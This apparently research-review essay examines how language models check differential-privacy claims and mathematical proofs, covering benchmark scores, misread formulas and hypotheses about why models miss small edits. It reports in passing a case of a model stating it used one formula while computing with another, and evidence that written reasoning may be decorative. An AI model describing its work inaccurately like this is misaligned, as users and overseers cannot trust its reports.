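| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.748 | 18% | 20% |
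| GPT-5-High | 0.742 | 15% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.614 | 15% | 42% |
| GPT-5-Minimal | 0.548 | 31% | 39% |
| Claude-Opus-4.5 | 0.487 | 22% | 54% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 0.362 | 14% | 72% |
| Always yes | 0.503 | 100% | 0% |
| Always no | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Every model in the table is more likely to reject a true claim than to accept a false one, so the models don't simply approve whatever looks like a published algorithm. Goedel-Prover-V2, which has the lowest F1, accepts slightly fewer false claims than GPT-5-High, but only because it rejects most true claims as well as most false ones. The stronger models do better mainly because they accept more of the true claims.

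Small differences between rows are weak evidence that one model is better than another. The paper's margins of error cover variation between runs, but not the added uncertainty from the choice of questions. With 83 false claims, a false acceptance rate of 10% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is too large to separate GPT-5.5-High from Gemini-3.1-Pro. Newer models are not always better on this measure, since GPT-5.4-High accepts about 16% of false claims, much like GPT-5-High.

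Scores for single topics are even harder to interpret. On private gradient descent, Gemini-3-Pro scores 0.92 and GPT-5-High 0.94, but 12 of the 13 claims are false, so answering no every time would also score 0.92. Their scores on privacy accounting, 0.92 and 0.95, are more impressive because five of the 12 claims on that topic are true. Both models score 0.33 on smooth sensitivity, a way of fitting the noise to the data, but that topic has only three questions.

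Some of GPT-5-High's correct answers clearly involve more than comparing a formula with the usual one. One question concerns the exponential mechanism, which picks a candidate at random and favours high scores. The usual formula weights a candidate with score q by e^(εq/(2Δ)), where Δ is the score's sensitivity. The question uses a count as the score, with Δ = 1, and omits the 2, so the weight is e^(εq). GPT-5-High correctly accepted the claim that this satisfies ε-differential privacy. Under add/remove, a new record can raise one count but cannot lower any, so the 2 is unnecessary. The response included a proof of this and a warning that the same code would satisfy only 2ε-differential privacy under replace-one.

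The noise in a private mean can also look too small and still be correct. Kulesza and colleagues describe a version for values between 0 and C that first subtracts C/2 from every value. This halves the sensitivity of the sum, so noise of scale C/ε is enough, whereas the standard version needs 2C/ε.

GPT-5-High also detected a false claim about a training procedure that stops early once the total loss passes a threshold. The noise on the training steps was sufficient, but checking the loss reads the data again, and the algorithm didn't limit how much one record could add to that loss.

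In a related task for humans, Chu and colleagues gave 24 students two flawed programs with five mistakes in total. Students with conventional training found 15% of the mistakes on average, while those trained on worked and faulty examples found 67%. Most of the students were new to differential privacy, and they had to locate the errors, which is harder than answering yes or no.

### The sum that stops at n-1

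The benchmark's answer to the n-1 question is no. GPT-5-High and Gemini-3-Pro each gave that answer in one of five runs, while GPT-5.4-High, GPT-5.5-High and Gemini-3.1-Pro never did. In total, two of the 25 runs matched the benchmark.

A model can answer yes with or without noticing the edit. It might read the limit correctly and conclude that leaving out the last record does not raise the sensitivity, which is true if deleting a record keeps the others in order. Or it might misread n-1 as n and analyse the standard algorithm instead.

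In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues report that the models derived their answers as if the sum ran to n. This is good evidence that the models misread the line, whether or not "yes" is the right answer, but it covers only the models tested by then. A "yes" from GPT-5.5-High doesn't by itself show that it made the same mistake. A "no" doesn't prove careful reading either, since a model could reach it by arguing that the sensitivity doubles, which is wrong under every reading of the question.

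The maintainers originally gave the sensitivity as 2C in their note on the question, but since June 2026 they have described it only as possibly larger than C. The new description is correct if neighbouring datasets can arrive in unrelated orders, but the maintainers did not add this assumption to the question, and they kept the label at "no". Changing the label to "yes" would raise GPT-5.5-High's accuracy on the research set from 0.882 to 0.890.

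### Parts that are disjoint only from their neighbours

Another question alters the condition for parallel composition to require only that each part of the dataset be disjoint from the next. Gemini-3.1-Pro correctly rejected the claim in one run out of five, and the other four models accepted it every time.

Three parts are enough for a counterexample. If parts 1 and 3 both contain everyone under 40 and part 2 contains everyone else, adding a 30-year-old changes two parts, and the combined loss can be 2ε instead of ε.

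The question's wording is imperfect because it also calls the collection of parts a "partition", which normally means that no two parts overlap. With that meaning and the add/remove neighbour relation, the claim is true, but the condition on consecutive parts becomes redundant, which should make a careful reader suspicious. The question doesn't specify a neighbour relation either, and Guerra-Balboa and colleagues showed that under replace-one the claim can fail even if no parts overlap. So the answer is yes only if the reader assumes add/remove and lets the word "partition" override the stated condition. The label is much better supported here than in the n-1 question.

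Wang and colleagues print a wrong answer in which GPT-5-High calls the partition "disjoint and data-independent" and infers that a changed record affects exactly one part. The answer never mentions that the stated condition covers only consecutive parts, so the model misread the condition as well as reaching the wrong verdict.

GPT-5-High can account for overlap when the question mentions it. When asked about a histogram whose bins were "potentially non-disjoint", it counted how many bins one record could affect and built a correct counterexample from three identical bins. Its error on the altered composition rule therefore doesn't come from a general inability to see that overlap increases privacy loss.

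### Sensitivity of the wrong quantity

The third case involves output perturbation, a method that finds the parameters w* that minimise an objective F and then adds noise to them. The noise has to match the sensitivity of w*, which is how far the minimiser can move between neighbouring datasets. In the altered version, Δ is the sensitivity of F instead. The labelled answer was "no", and the share of runs in which models gave it ranged from 0% for Gemini-3-Pro to 60% (three runs out of five) for GPT-5-High.

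The two sensitivities can be very different. Let x₁ be a record equal to 0 or 1, and let

F(w) = −Δ · e^(−(w − Rx₁)²).

This function is a valley of depth Δ with its lowest point at 0 if x₁ = 0 and at R if x₁ = 1. Changing x₁ changes F(w) by at most Δ for every w, but it moves the minimiser by R, which can be as large as we like. If R = 10Δ, adding noise of scale Δ/ε to the minimiser gives a privacy loss of 10ε.

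The claim is therefore false if read literally, but there is some reason to read it as being about the minimiser, w*, instead of the value of F. The question refers to the "L₂ sensitivity" of F, and L₂ is a way of measuring the length of a vector. The minimiser is a vector, but the value of F is a single number, so the "L₂" label would add nothing. In the published result behind the question, Δ refers to the minimiser.

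On a closely related question with the same wording about F, GPT-5-High's answer includes both readings. It notes that the guarantee fails if Δ belongs to the objective, but calls the other reading the usual one and concludes that the claim holds. The model read the line correctly but answered a corrected version of the question. It should have answered the question as written, or at least made its yes conditional. The conclusion alone would mislead a user, but someone who read the whole answer would find the problem.

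The second reason for answering "no" in the benchmark's notes on that related question is that the noise formula for δ > 0 is incorrect. This reason is weak because, if Δ is the sensitivity of the minimiser, the altered formula gives noise at least 1.38 times as large as ε-differential privacy requires, so the guarantee still holds. GPT-5-High's answer includes this argument too.

### Published errors in the sparse vector technique

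Models do much better on the sparse vector technique, even though several experts have gotten it wrong. Among the older models, Gemini-3-Pro scores 0.92 on this topic and GPT-5-High scores 0.80. The strongest models in the revised version score between 0.92 and 1.00.

Lyu and colleagues published the flawed versions of this technique side by side, with refutations, years before any of these models existed, and Wang and colleagues used that work as a source for their questions. A model can therefore recognise a faulty version as a known error. The sum that stops at n-1 and the rule about consecutive parts came from edits to standard results, so a model is much less likely to have encountered them as known errors.

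The comparison is weak evidence at best, because there are only eight sparse vector questions. The correct answer to five of them is no, so a model that always answered no would score 0.63. The published errors may also be easier to detect for other reasons, since some leave out noise altogether.

### Paraphrased questions and graded reasoning

To test whether the models were relying on memory, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 reword all 42 true claims in the research set by changing the notation and rearranging the steps. A human expert checked that the meaning was the same. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 0.805 to 0.810 for Gemini-3-Pro and staying at 0.771 for GPT-5-High. The researchers conclude that memorisation alone does not explain the scores.

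This result shows that the models don't depend on the exact symbols of a published formula, but it gives little evidence about whether they accept an altered claim because it resembles a familiar one. The test included no false claims, and the instructions required GPT-5 to keep the name of each algorithm. A model that answers yes because it recognises a well-known method would therefore do equally well before and after the rewording.

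A yes-or-no score also hides bad arguments for correct answers. The researchers had GPT-5.4-High grade the reasoning behind the responses and concluded that strong reasoning models' answers are generally trustworthy. In one printed example, the grader accepted GPT-5-High's counterexample with three identical bins but marked a minor gap, because the response also implied that overlapping bins always break the guarantee, when in some special cases they don't.

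The grader, GPT-5.4-High, also found the flaw in GPT-5-High's argument about consecutive parts, which is that the condition does not rule out overlap between parts further apart. Yet GPT-5.4-High had accepted the same claim in all five of its own attempts. Grading a finished argument is a different task from answering the question, and it is easier if the grader has the correct verdict.

However, its grades are not fully reliable. It marked a fatal error in the answer about the minimiser because the answer used an assumption missing from the question, which is a fair criticism. But it also marked the answer as failing to address the incorrect noise formula for δ > 0, even though the answer correctly proved that this formula gives enough noise under that assumption.

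## Why a model reads the altered line as the standard one

A model that answers the n-1 question as if the sum ran to n may have lost track of the change while processing the formula, choosing a theorem to apply, or filling in a constant. Five explanations are plausible, and several may apply to the same answer. Most of the evidence comes from tasks in which a model solves an altered version of a familiar problem, which is similar to checking an altered derivation but not the same.

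### Restoring the expected text

People correct text as they read it. In the noisy-channel account of reading, a reader treats the words on the page as a possibly corrupted copy of what the writer meant. The reader then weighs how likely each meaning is against how likely each slip is, as Bayes' rule describes.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 99.9% of authors who write down the private mean intend the sum to run to n, and 0.1% intend n-1. Suppose also that 1% of those who intend n write n-1 by mistake. Out of 100,000 formulas, 999 then show n-1 by accident and 100 show it on purpose. A reader who sees n-1 should still believe that the author meant the standard form with probability

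(0.999 × 0.01) / (0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 1) ≈ 0.91.

Restoring the n is the best guess at what the author intended, but it is a mistake for a checker, because a checker has to decide whether the formula as written has the guarantee. The starting probabilities are also wrong for a test. If half of the formulas a checker sees contain a deliberate edit, the same calculation gives the standard form a probability of about 1%.

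If this explanation is right, a model should miss more changes when the standard form is more familiar and the slip is easier to make. It should also sometimes write the standard line when asked to repeat the altered one.

Models do interpret ordinary sentences this way. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) tested an early version of ChatGPT on implausible sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter." ChatGPT read 74% of them non-literally, for instance by making the daughter the recipient. It did so for 92% of sentences like this one, where a single missing "to" would explain the oddity. People also read a sentence non-literally more often when the error that would explain it is an easy one to make. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) reports that a noisy-channel calculation also helps predict how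 strongly people fall for sentences that sound acceptable but make no coherent comparison.

A heavier workload can strengthen the tendency. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini shifted towards plausible readings of implausible sentences when they had to do a second task at the same time. Other models did not show this pattern. Checking a derivation also combines reading with other work, but these results on sentence comprehension don't show how large the effect would be there.

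Restoration can even happen during copying. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) describes a student who wrote 3 + 2 = 6 in a quiz. GPT-4.1-mini transcribed the page three times and silently corrected the sum on the third. An instruction not to correct errors stopped this in the example, though not in every case. In *LinguDistill* (2026), a small image-reading model with a strengthened language component failed on 11 of 50 images of meaningless text, compared with 4 for the version without it. It misread "PEAEC" as "peace", for example. Both papers involve images, in which characters can be hard to make out, whereas a model that receives a formula as text receives the "-1" exactly.

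Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the typo explanation directly in *Recitation over Reasoning*. They collected 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, most of them at elementary-school level. Each pair has a classic problem and a slightly altered version that requires a different method. In one classic problem, two cars 300 km apart drive towards each other, and the model must work out when they meet. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other and never meet.

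Across 25 model configurations, scores on the altered problems were 52 points lower on average. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86 to 23 and OpenAI's o1 from 86 to 30. Telling the models that the problems were correct and to follow their literal meaning reduced the average gap only to 47 points.

If the models had mainly been correcting apparent typos on purpose, this instruction should have closed most of the gap. It did raise some scores, such as o1's, from 30 to 41. But it also made models raise needless objections to the wording of ordinary problems, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the originals fell from 82 to 44. The result counts against deliberate typo correction as the main cause. It is weaker evidence against automatic correction, because an instruction to be literal may have no effect on a substitution the model does not detect.

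Models do sometimes correct an altered problem deliberately. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. One puzzle included an explicit statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem. In its written reasoning, a model dismissed the statement as a typo, then solved the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers also tried three hints telling Qwen3-32B to trust the problem as written. Its accuracy on altered problems from a mathematics competition rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%, compared with 73% on the original problems.

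### Recognising a theorem by its outline

A model could also read the altered line correctly and still go wrong, if the general shape of the argument leads it to recall a known theorem and apply the conclusion without checking the conditions. If so, the model should be able to copy the altered line perfectly and then judge the derivation as if it contained the standard one.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 279 of the hardest problems from a standard set of high-school competition questions. Annotators with strong mathematical backgrounds made two small edits to each. A simple edit changed the answer but left the method intact, while a hard edit made the original method inapplicable. The models could not use tools. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 18 models.

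| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

The drop in the last column overstates the effect of familiarity, because the hard edits also made the problems more difficult. To separate the two effects, Huang and colleagues examined cases where a model had solved an easier version of a problem but failed on the hard one. Based on 20 errors they inspected by hand, they attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods. The sample is too small to rank the models.

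In one of their examples, a model reads the edit correctly but still gives the answer to the original problem. Ten people sit at a round table, and three of them are chosen at random to give presentations. The original problem asks for the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the altered version the presenters have an order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must therefore sit consecutively with the second presenter in the middle. This is true of a third of the consecutive arrangements, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet restated both conditions correctly, observed that all three people must be consecutive, and answered 1/12. It had treated a necessary condition as sufficient, which reduced the altered problem to the original one.

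*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 genuine riddles and on altered versions of them. One riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and ride out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is simply three days later. The models answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while 100 human participants scored 50.5% and 80.5%. Harder mathematics cannot explain the models' lower score on the altered riddles, because the edits make the problems easier.

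Fascendini and colleagues also measured how well each model had memorised each riddle by giving it the first 40% of the text and asking it to continue word for word. Better memorisation was associated with higher odds of solving the original riddle (odds ratio 1.43) and lower odds of solving the altered version (0.76). This links the errors to familiarity with the particular text. The models ran without extended reasoning and had to explain their answers in one sentence, so the error rates may not apply to a model that reasons at length.

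One objection is that a model behaves rationally when it looks for a trick in a text worded like a riddle, since nearly all such texts contain one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that what we call this behaviour makes no difference, because the model still does not evaluate what the problem requires. That is a fair judgement of the answer, but the distinction matters for finding the cause. A model that infers what the writer probably meant should change its answer when it learns that the text is exact, while a model that never tests a theorem's conditions has no reason to. The small effect of the literal-reading instruction in Yan and colleagues' experiment favours the second explanation.

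Jang and colleagues tried to measure the two stages separately. They had a language model judge whether the reasoning in the first 15 paragraphs of each response reflected the altered condition, then computed accuracy among the responses that passed. On the puzzles, 84% of Qwen3-32B's responses passed without extended reasoning, and 74% of those were correct. With extended reasoning, 96% passed, but only 38% of those were correct. The responses with extended reasoning therefore reflected the altered condition more often, but those that did were more likely to reach a wrong answer.

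Extended reasoning also lowered accuracy for most of the other models in that study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 73% to 53% on the puzzles, although Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 66%. Reasoning helped, however, in a 2026 study by Ran, Ma and colleagues, *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, which altered one condition in each of a set of textbook problems so that the usual method no longer applied. Turning on reasoning reduced the resulting failures for every model tested with and without it, but did not eliminate them. Longer reasoning may have hurt only the early reasoning models, or only performance on puzzles with trivial answers.

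Ran and colleagues also worked out in advance which wrong values the usual method would give. Several models returned exactly those values, including seven of nine configurations on a problem that pushed a standard approximation outside its valid range. An exact match is better evidence than a low score that a model used the usual method, because an unrelated mistake would rarely produce the same number. On problems whose original version a model could solve, the failure rate ranged from 36% for the weakest configuration to 3% for the strongest, so the best models do adapt to most changed conditions. Scores did not drop significantly when only the numbers or the wording changed.

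A model may commit to a method very early. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that models trained on other models' written solutions chose a strategy based more on irrelevant wording than on the structure of the problem. On arithmetic with altered rules, making the response begin with a word such as "Okay" led to more backtracking and improved performance by up to 60%. If the opening word alone can change the method, a familiar outline could plausibly do so too.

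### Supplying the usual assumptions

Some edits delete a condition instead of changing one. A model may then fill the gap from the usual statement of the result. Wang and colleagues concluded that this happened with output perturbation, where models took Δ to be the sensitivity of the minimiser. If this explanation is right, errors should occur only where the question leaves something unspecified, and adding one sentence that specifies it should remove them.

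Filling gaps is often right, since mathematical writing rarely states every condition. A reader of the n-1 question, for example, has to assume something about the order of the records. Yan and colleagues told their annotators to avoid problems that need such assumptions. One example, a running race in space where nobody could hear the starting gun, was rejected because a model might reasonably assume that the race takes place inside a space station.

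Models tend to make the common assumption even when the problem needs a different one. *BrainBench* (2026) asks, for example, whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Walking is normally sensible for a short trip, but a car wash requires the car. Models averaged 40% on questions with an unstated physical constraint like this one, although they have the relevant knowledge about car washes.

Missing conditions cannot explain errors on questions that state the unusual condition. In one of Jang and colleagues' puzzles, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model changed this to "temporarily infertile" and produced the Fibonacci sequence. In one of their mathematics problems, models treated a positive real number z as a complex number of modulus 4, as in the original problem. These errors seem more like restoration or a theorem applied by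 its outline, because the models replaced a condition given in the question. The same is true of the rule about consecutive parts, where the question includes the weaker condition.

### Recalling a sensitivity instead of computing it

A model might also read the formula correctly, choose the right theorem, and then insert a memorized sensitivity or noise scale. The answers on report-noisy-max, where models reused the ordinary Laplace scale, fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Laplace mechanism is more common in training data.

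The models scored well on the textbook Laplace questions, and some of the functions in those questions have no well-known sensitivity, so the models cannot be relying on memory for every function. They may still compute the sensitivity when a function is unfamiliar and recall it when the function is familiar, as the explanation requires.

The block totals are a better test than the n-1 question of whether a model computes the sensitivity or recalls it. Changing the lower limit in the block totals raises the sensitivity from 1 to 2, so a model that answers 1 has probably not counted the overlap. The n-1 question can't distinguish recall from computation, because both give the same sensitivity if the records keep their order.

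Ran and colleagues report a case in which a model replaced the specified formula with a familiar one. A problem about smoke drifting on an overcast night required Turner's dispersion coefficients. GPT-5.5 computed the spread of the smoke with Briggs's coefficients but described the result as using Turner's. Across all models, only 2 of 48 attempts at the problem succeeded. A model can also reproduce a formula incorrectly from memory. Briggs's expression for the sideways spread at distance x is 0.08x(1 + 0.0001x)^(−1/2), but Qwen-3.5-397B used 0.08x^0.90. At 1,000 metres, the correct expression gives about 76 metres and the incorrect one about 40.

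### Agreeing with the claim in the question

Training on human approval may teach a model to agree with what a user proposes. The model would then tend to answer "yes" when asked whether an algorithm satisfies a guarantee. If this were the main cause, the model should answer "yes" too often overall, and it should miss changes to unfamiliar formulas as often as changes to familiar ones.

The benchmark's overall results count against a general tendency to accept claims. Of the 125 research-level claims, 42 are true. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-5.5-High accepted about 44 per run, Gemini-3.1-Pro about 40, GPT-5.4-High about 50 and Claude-Opus-4.5 about 38. Only GPT-5.4-High accepted noticeably more than 42. A weaker tendency that affects only a few uncertain questions could still exist, because it would hardly change these totals.

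Models do seem unlikely to reject a question's premise. Yan and colleagues included 32 text problems with no solution, and each model recognised fewer than 15% of them, with o1 at 14% and DeepSeek-R1 at 3%. With the literal-reading instruction and one worked example of an unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5 rose from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1 reached only 11%. This may come more from exposure to textbook exercises, almost all of which have solutions, than from deference to the user.

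A cleaner test would vary what the user appears to believe. *Pigeonholing* (2026) has a suitable design. It took spatial-reasoning problems that a model solved every time, placed a random wrong number in an earlier turn, and asked again. For privacy claims, an experimenter could ask both whether the algorithm satisfies the guarantee and whether it violates it, since a model that merely agrees would say yes to both.

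### Written reasoning and internal computation

Much of this evidence comes from what models write. It is a useful clue when a model labels a condition a typo, or restates it correctly and then ignores it, but the text may not describe the computation that produced the answer. GPT-5.5's statement that it had used Turner's coefficients did not match what it computed, and the researchers could see this only because the model had to submit code they could run.

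*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests the connection between written reasoning and answers by deleting steps from the reasoning. On one medical question, Claude Opus gave two steps and GPT-5.4 gave five. Removing any single step left the correct answer unchanged, so the paper calls the steps decorative. That conclusion is too strong, because a model may have used a step that it can reconstruct from the remaining text. Still, the test shows that an answer can be insensitive to the reasoning written above it. So if a response to an altered derivation contains "the sum from 1 to n", the model did not necessarily misread the line at the start. It may have settled on a verdict and then written an argument to match.

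*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) examines the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a model reads and updates. The researchers recorded it at the end of questions that need reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3, and questions that need recall, such as the capital of the USA. They averaged the recordings for each type of question, took the difference between the two averages as a direction, and tested whether adding or removing that direction shifted the model between reasoning and recall. If a familiar formula pushed the model towards recall, a measurement like this might detect it.

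The sets of questions differ in subject as well as in the kind of thinking they need, so the direction may partly separate arithmetic from geography rather than one kind of thinking from another. A direction found in one version of a model may also be wrong after further training, a question that *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) raises.

Studies of conflict between memory and text are closer to this case, although they concern facts instead of derivations. Researchers give a model a passage that contradicts a fact it has memorised and trace which internal components favour each source. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues (2023) identified attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, that promote either the passage or the memorised fact. Li and colleagues (2025) then found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict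 changes slightly. Changing n to n-1 is about as slight a conflict as a formula allows, so results from flatly contradicted facts may not carry over. Identifying a head that favours memory also doesn't show whether the model has restored a symbol, assumed a condition or recalled a constant.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A suitable experiment would use claims whose truth does not depend on how one reads the question. The block totals provide matched versions of one such claim, that the release is ε-differentially private, which is false when the lower limit is (b-1)m but true when it is (b-1)m + 1 or (b-1)m + 2. Because the + 2 version is edited but still true, it would help show whether a model detects the edit and works out its effect or rejects anything unusual.

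Each version would appear in both familiar notation and unfamiliar notation that defines the same ranges with new symbols. *A2RBench* (2026) similarly measures how much models' scores on abstract puzzles fall when new symbols replace familiar ones. In half of the trials, the model would also have to copy the sum's limits exactly before answering. The explanations predict different results for the false claims.

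| Explanation | Copied range | Effect of unfamiliar notation | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring the expected text | Often the standard one | Fewer misses | Giving the range again in words removes most misses |
| Recognising the outline | Correct | Fewer misses | Naming the usual theorem brings the misses back |
| Supplying assumptions | Correct | Depends on whether the theorem is still recognisable | Misses occur only if a condition is absent |
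| Recalling a sensitivity | Correct | Fewer misses | The model states 1 where the sensitivity is 2 |
| Agreeing with the claim | Correct | Little change | Reversing the question reverses the verdict |

Stating the unusual range twice works as a test because two independent slips are much rarer than one. In the earlier illustration, the probability that the author meant the standard form falls from 91% to about 9% if both the formula and a sentence give the unusual range. A model that considers how likely a slip is should then switch to the unusual reading, whereas one that recognises the theorem by its outline should hardly change its reading. To test the explanation about assumptions, the experiment would also need claims with a condition deleted, such as parallel composition without the requirement that the parts be disjoint.

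A model can also miscopy a formula for reasons other than restoring the standard version. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that models' copying errors almost always begin at words that occur more than once in the text, and the symbols m and b recur throughout the block formula. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) describes a harder test, in which GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro copy 1,000 letters of a repeating pattern with occasional changes. One formula is far shorter, but the experimenter should still count both changes from unusual limits to standard ones and changes from standard limits to unusual ones. Restoration seldom produces the second kind, while ordinary copying errors should not favor either.

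The copying instruction may also draw the model's attention to the range and so change the process it is supposed to reveal. Trials without the instruction are therefore needed to show how often the model misses the edit unprompted. Unfamiliar notation also has a side effect, because it makes every question harder. If the model becomes unsure and starts answering "no", it would appear to detect more edits, so the analysis has to include false alarms on the two true versions.

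The experiment would need more questions than the existing benchmark has. If the groups are independent, it would need about 200 false claims per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in false acceptances from 20% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level. The claims would have to come from many different derivations, since 200 copies of the block formula would measure only how models handle that formula. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity could add a direct measurement by training a simple classifier to recover the lower limit from the residual stream, first where the formula ends and again just before the verdict. If the classifier recovers the edited limit at the first point and the standard one at the second, the model encoded the edit and lost it later.

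## How well models find single errors in other mathematical proofs

Models also overlook errors in other areas of mathematics. In a July 2026 test, GPT-5.5 accepted about a quarter of the invalid university-level proofs, and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted more than 60%. Such figures depend heavily on whether researchers planted the errors in correct solutions or collected mistakes that models made on their own.

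### Errors planted in correct solutions

For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) made 95 pairs of correct and flawed solutions to questions in mathematics, physics and related subjects. They had GPT-4 rewrite expert solutions to include an error, then reviewed every flawed version by hand, revising some and discarding others. Five models judged both versions of each solution. The results date from March 2025.

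| Model | Flawed solutions detected | Right error named | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 99% | 75% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95% | 64% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 58% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85% | 48% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 52% | 29% |

These models accepted few solutions with planted errors but rejected many correct ones. The way the errors were planted may explain both results. All but four of the flawed solutions end in a wrong answer, so a model can solve the problem itself and reject any solution with a different answer, without finding the faulty step. A model that does this will also reject a correct solution whenever its own answer is wrong. This would explain why o3-mini rejected nearly every flawed solution but named the right error in only three quarters of them.

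Errors are much harder to find when the conclusion is correct. Recchia and colleagues also had models read explanations of whether a computer program works. o3-mini identified the flaw 60% of the time when the explanation reached the wrong verdict, but only 24% of the time when faulty reasoning led to the right one. Human programmers did about as well, at 60% and 26%, although their low agreement on the harder set suggests that some of those flaws are a matter of opinion.

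*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on writing, checking and completing proofs. The proofs use a small logical notation whose symbols have no outside meaning, so a model cannot recall a known theorem, and a program decides whether each proof is correct. The strongest models did well on several of the basic tasks. But models often wrote proofs containing a faulty step that they rejected when they saw the same step on its own, which means that being able to recognise an error is not enough to notice it in the middle of an argument.

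### The effect of proof length

In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (October 2025), Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues took human-written proofs and changed one line in each, for instance by reversing an inequality or altering a quantifier, a negation or a number. These edits are much like those in the privacy benchmark. Reasoning models then had to judge whether each proof was correct and, if not, identify the faulty line. The models in the paper include DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

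Accuracy fell sharply as the proofs got longer. The researchers plotted accuracy against length but did not give overall detection or false-alarm rates. Models also sometimes reported errors in unedited proofs. Some of those reports may be right, because the collection of proofs is noisy.

Part of the decline would occur even if models checked every line equally well. Suppose a checker catches a wrong line 90% of the time, objects to 1% of correct lines, and reports the first line it objects to. To locate an error, the checker must first accept every earlier line. If the error is equally likely to be on any line, the checker locates it 86% of the time in a 10-line proof but only 57% of the time in a 100-line proof. It also rejects about 10% of correct 10-line proofs and 63% of correct 100-line proofs.

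This problem would not show up if the checker were scored only on whether it called a flawed proof wrong. An objection to a correct line would then count as a success, so it would score 91% on flawed 10-line proofs and 96% on flawed 100-line ones.

This calculation gives a gradual decline, but Rameshkumar and colleagues found a steep one, which suggests that the models also checked each line less well in longer proofs. They saw a similar collapse in an artificial task in which models chose the next step in a chain of deductions. Accuracy began to collapse when the right choice required looking somewhere between 10 and 64 steps ahead. About half of the proofs in their collection have more than 16 lines. Newer models can probably handle longer proofs. Length cannot explain the answers to the n-1 question, which is only a few lines long.

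### Errors that models make themselves

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 888 model-written proofs for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Experts with PhD-level training marked each proof as valid or invalid and located the errors. The table's middle column counts a rejection only if another model judged that the reason given matched the experts' analysis.

| Model | Invalid proofs detected | Detected for the right reason | Valid proofs rejected |
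|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73% | 55% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71% | 56% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 51% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 39% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39% | 32% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 35% | 4% |

Among the six models in the table, those that detected more errors generally also rejected more valid proofs. Differences in strictness don't fully explain the results, because GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.5 on both measures. Skill at writing proofs is a poor predictor of error detection. Claude Opus 4.8 was second only to GPT-5.5 at proving the undergraduate problems, but it detected the fewest errors of the six.

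The rates would probably be better on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues removed proofs that were trivial to judge and kept plausible ones for which a smaller model's verdicts were inconsistent. Their results date from July 2026, so they don't cover models released since.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was more lenient with these proofs than with the research-level privacy claims. It accepted 51% of the invalid proofs, compared with 8% of the false privacy claims, and rejected 6% of the valid proofs, compared with 21% of the true claims. Greater difficulty alone should have raised both error rates. One possible reason for the leniency is that each proof argues for its conclusion, while a privacy question contains only an algorithm and a claim. GPT-5.5's results differed less between the two tasks. At its "high" setting, it accepted 26% of invalid proofs and 10% of false privacy claims, and rejected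 22% of valid proofs and 15% of true privacy claims.

Earlier models show the same leniency towards written solutions. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written for recent olympiad-level problems. About 42% of the steps were wrong, partly because any step that builds on a mistake also counts as wrong. The researchers tested 29 checkers, and the weakest accepted almost everything.

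The October 2025 paper mainly reports averages of the scores on correct and incorrect steps, but these are enough to calculate the separate rates for each. GPT-4.1 detected about 14% of the wrong steps and rejected 2% of the correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4 detected 44% and rejected 2.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 79% and rejected 12%. GPT-5 scored about 94% on one kind of step and about 79% on the other, but the averages don't show which is which.

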